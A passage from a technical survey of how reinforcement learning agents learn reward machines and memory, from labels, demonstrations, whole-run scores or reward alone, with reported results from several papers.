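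For each step in the recorded runs, the search counts the different labels that ever followed the same machine state and current label. It then adds up the logarithms of these counts and looks for the machine with the smallest sum. From the hallway, an agent with no memory might next see the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie, which makes five possibilities. If the machine records that the cookie is in the green room, only three remain, so that step's contribution to the sum falls from $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

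This score depends only on which labels are possible, not on how likely they are, so a memory that changes the probability of a cookie from 10% to 90% doesn't improve the score. The method also needs detectors for all the relevant labels. In three partially observable environments, it did much better than standard deep learning agents with recurrent memory.

### What demonstrations reveal

Demonstrations can provide the structure of a task when the rewards are too sparse to learn from. Camacho, Zeng and colleagues (2021) built reward machines from demonstrations for robots that handle objects using camera images. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, they report that a standard deep Q-network failed to learn good policies even for very simple tasks. Adding the machine's state helped, and adding its rewards as well helped much more. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic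 Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) also use images to learn which events should change the machine's state, so the designer doesn't have to define them.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask when behaviour alone is enough to identify the reward machine. They assume that the demonstrator is optimal for a reward plus an entropy bonus, and that the observer knows the exact probability of each action in each state after every sequence of labels up to some length. The observer sees neither the rewards nor the machine's state.

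The method relies on the rule that two label sequences must lead to different machine states if the demonstrator is in the same environment state after both but acts with different probabilities. A logic solver finds the smallest machine that satisfies all the constraints this rule produces, and a standard method then finds rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal.

If the true machine has at most $u$ states, label sequences of length $|S|u^2$ are long enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour forever. When two candidate machines run alongside the environment, there are at most $|S|u^2$ combinations of environment state and machine states, so a path to any combination can be shortened to that length by cutting out loops. In practice, much shorter sequences can be enough. For a robot that patrols four rooms with 16 cells in total, the bound is 256 labels, but sequences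 of six labels identified the machine up to the names of its states.

The method can't recover a distinction that never affects behaviour. In another example, a robot must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it earns 1 per step forever. If it enters the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, its actions make no difference to its reward, so it acts at random. More than 1,000 machines with four states fit this behaviour, and so does a machine with only three, because nothing in the data requires separate states for success and failure.

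Knowing the exact probabilities is a strong assumption. Probabilities estimated from a finite number of demonstrations almost always differ slightly, even after equivalent histories, so applying the rule literally would create far too many machine states. Shehab and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Learning from scores for whole runs

A person watching a robot may find it easier to score a whole run than to reward each step. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn both the memory and the rewards from such scores. Their model uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, whose internal vector $h$ serves as the memory:

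$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{predicted score} = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

Training adjusts $\delta$ and $R$ together to reduce the squared error in the predicted scores. A reinforcement learning agent then receives the predicted rewards and sees $h$ as part of its state.

In one of the five tasks, treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key. The table gives mean squared errors for this task.

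| Model | Error in score | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts only the score | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each reward | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Same, with the current step as a direct input to $R$ | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The second model predicts scores best but has much less accurate step rewards, which the researchers computed afterwards from changes in the predicted score. Many sets of step rewards add up to the same total, so scores alone don't determine them. Correct totals are enough to rank whole runs correctly, but the agent learns from individual steps. In a harder task, a lunar lander had to stay on its pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the last model reliably learned to hover.

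Across the five tasks, agents trained with the last model performed closest to agents that had the true memory and rewards, and in two tasks they did better. On nearly every measure, the model also outperformed the memoryless model with correct scores until the researchers swapped at least 30% of its own scores between runs. However, the scores came from formulas rather than people, whose mistakes may follow a pattern. The researchers also knew in advance that two numbers were enough for the memory in every task.

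### Learning a memory from reward alone

An agent can also treat updating its memory as another kind of action and keep the updates that lead to more reward. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give the agent a fixed number of memory values. At each step it draws a new value $m_t$ with probability $\nu(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the latest observation, and then an action with probability $\phi(a_t \mid m_t)$. If $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, the gradient of the expected return $J$ is

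$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla \log\bigl(\nu(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\phi(a_t \mid m_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The agent can estimate this from its own runs, so it needs no labels, demonstrations or model of the environment.

Kar and colleagues tested the method on two mazes with ambiguous views, a medical treatment problem with hidden side effects, a machine with hidden wear, and a pole-balancing task in which the agent saw only velocities. They used three to eight memory values and trained for a million steps with ten random seeds. The method had the highest median performance on all five tasks, ahead of two methods that learn a memory by predicting observations.

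Their theorem guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen at a poor policy. In the two-step gamble, suppose the agent's memory is random and its policy ignores the memory. Changing only the memory update has no effect because the policy doesn't use the memory. Changing only the policy has no effect either, because every policy succeeds half the time without information about the first payment. The gradient is therefore zero, although an agent that remembers the payment succeeds 75% of the time. Random starting values usually avoid this exact point, but learning can be very slow near it.

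### When reward does not teach the memory

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures how often agents with recurrent networks learn the memory a task requires. In each episode, a hidden automaton reads a sequence of symbols, about half chosen by the agent and the rest random. The agent sees every symbol and earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Allchin also trained a simple classifier to read the automaton's state from the network's internal activity.

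In one task, the agent had to make the final number of 1s even. A network trained directly on the correct state tracked it perfectly, so the network was able to remember it. But a basic policy-gradient agent did no better than random play, even with five times the usual training. A single random symbol late in the run makes odd and even equally likely, which hides the effect of earlier choices on the reward. A stronger algorithm, PPO, averaged about 80% of the best possible score, versus 67% for random play. Its network tracked the state only partly.

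The odd-or-even automaton is a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same state, so the agent can never forget the past. In the coffee machine, by contrast, a serving leads to the same state whatever happened before. Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new random automata. The agents failed to learn the state adequately for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others.

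Most of these failures came with low reward. The agents averaged at least 85% of the best possible score in only two of the 106 cases. But Allchin could calculate the best score because the automaton was known. A designer who doesn't know the automaton can't tell whether a low score comes from a missing memory, poor use of a good memory or a difficult task.

Extra information about the state can help. In a task that required counting modulo 5, Allchin added a symbol that revealed the automaton's state in one step out of ten and was otherwise random. Agents then earned 90% of the best possible score, or 93% if they also learned to predict the extra symbol. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes a related distinction between tasks that give rewards at the steps where the memory should change and tasks that don't.

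### A memory that is too small

If the memory is too small, a learning algorithm may still produce a plausible reward. Suppose half of the recorded coffee servings followed a request and earned 1, while the others earned 0. A memoryless model trained to minimise squared error assigns 0.5 to every serving. Its predictions are correct on average, but a robot that maximises this reward will keep serving coffee whether or not anyone has asked for it.

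The errors look like random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* warns that random rewards are hard to distinguish from rewards that depend on the past. One test is to check whether earlier events help predict the errors. Here the model's prediction is always 0.5 too low after a request and 0.5 too high otherwise, so a single extra bit removes the error. But the test can use only events the robot records. If the robot has no microphone, the requests never enter its data, and it can't learn to remember them.
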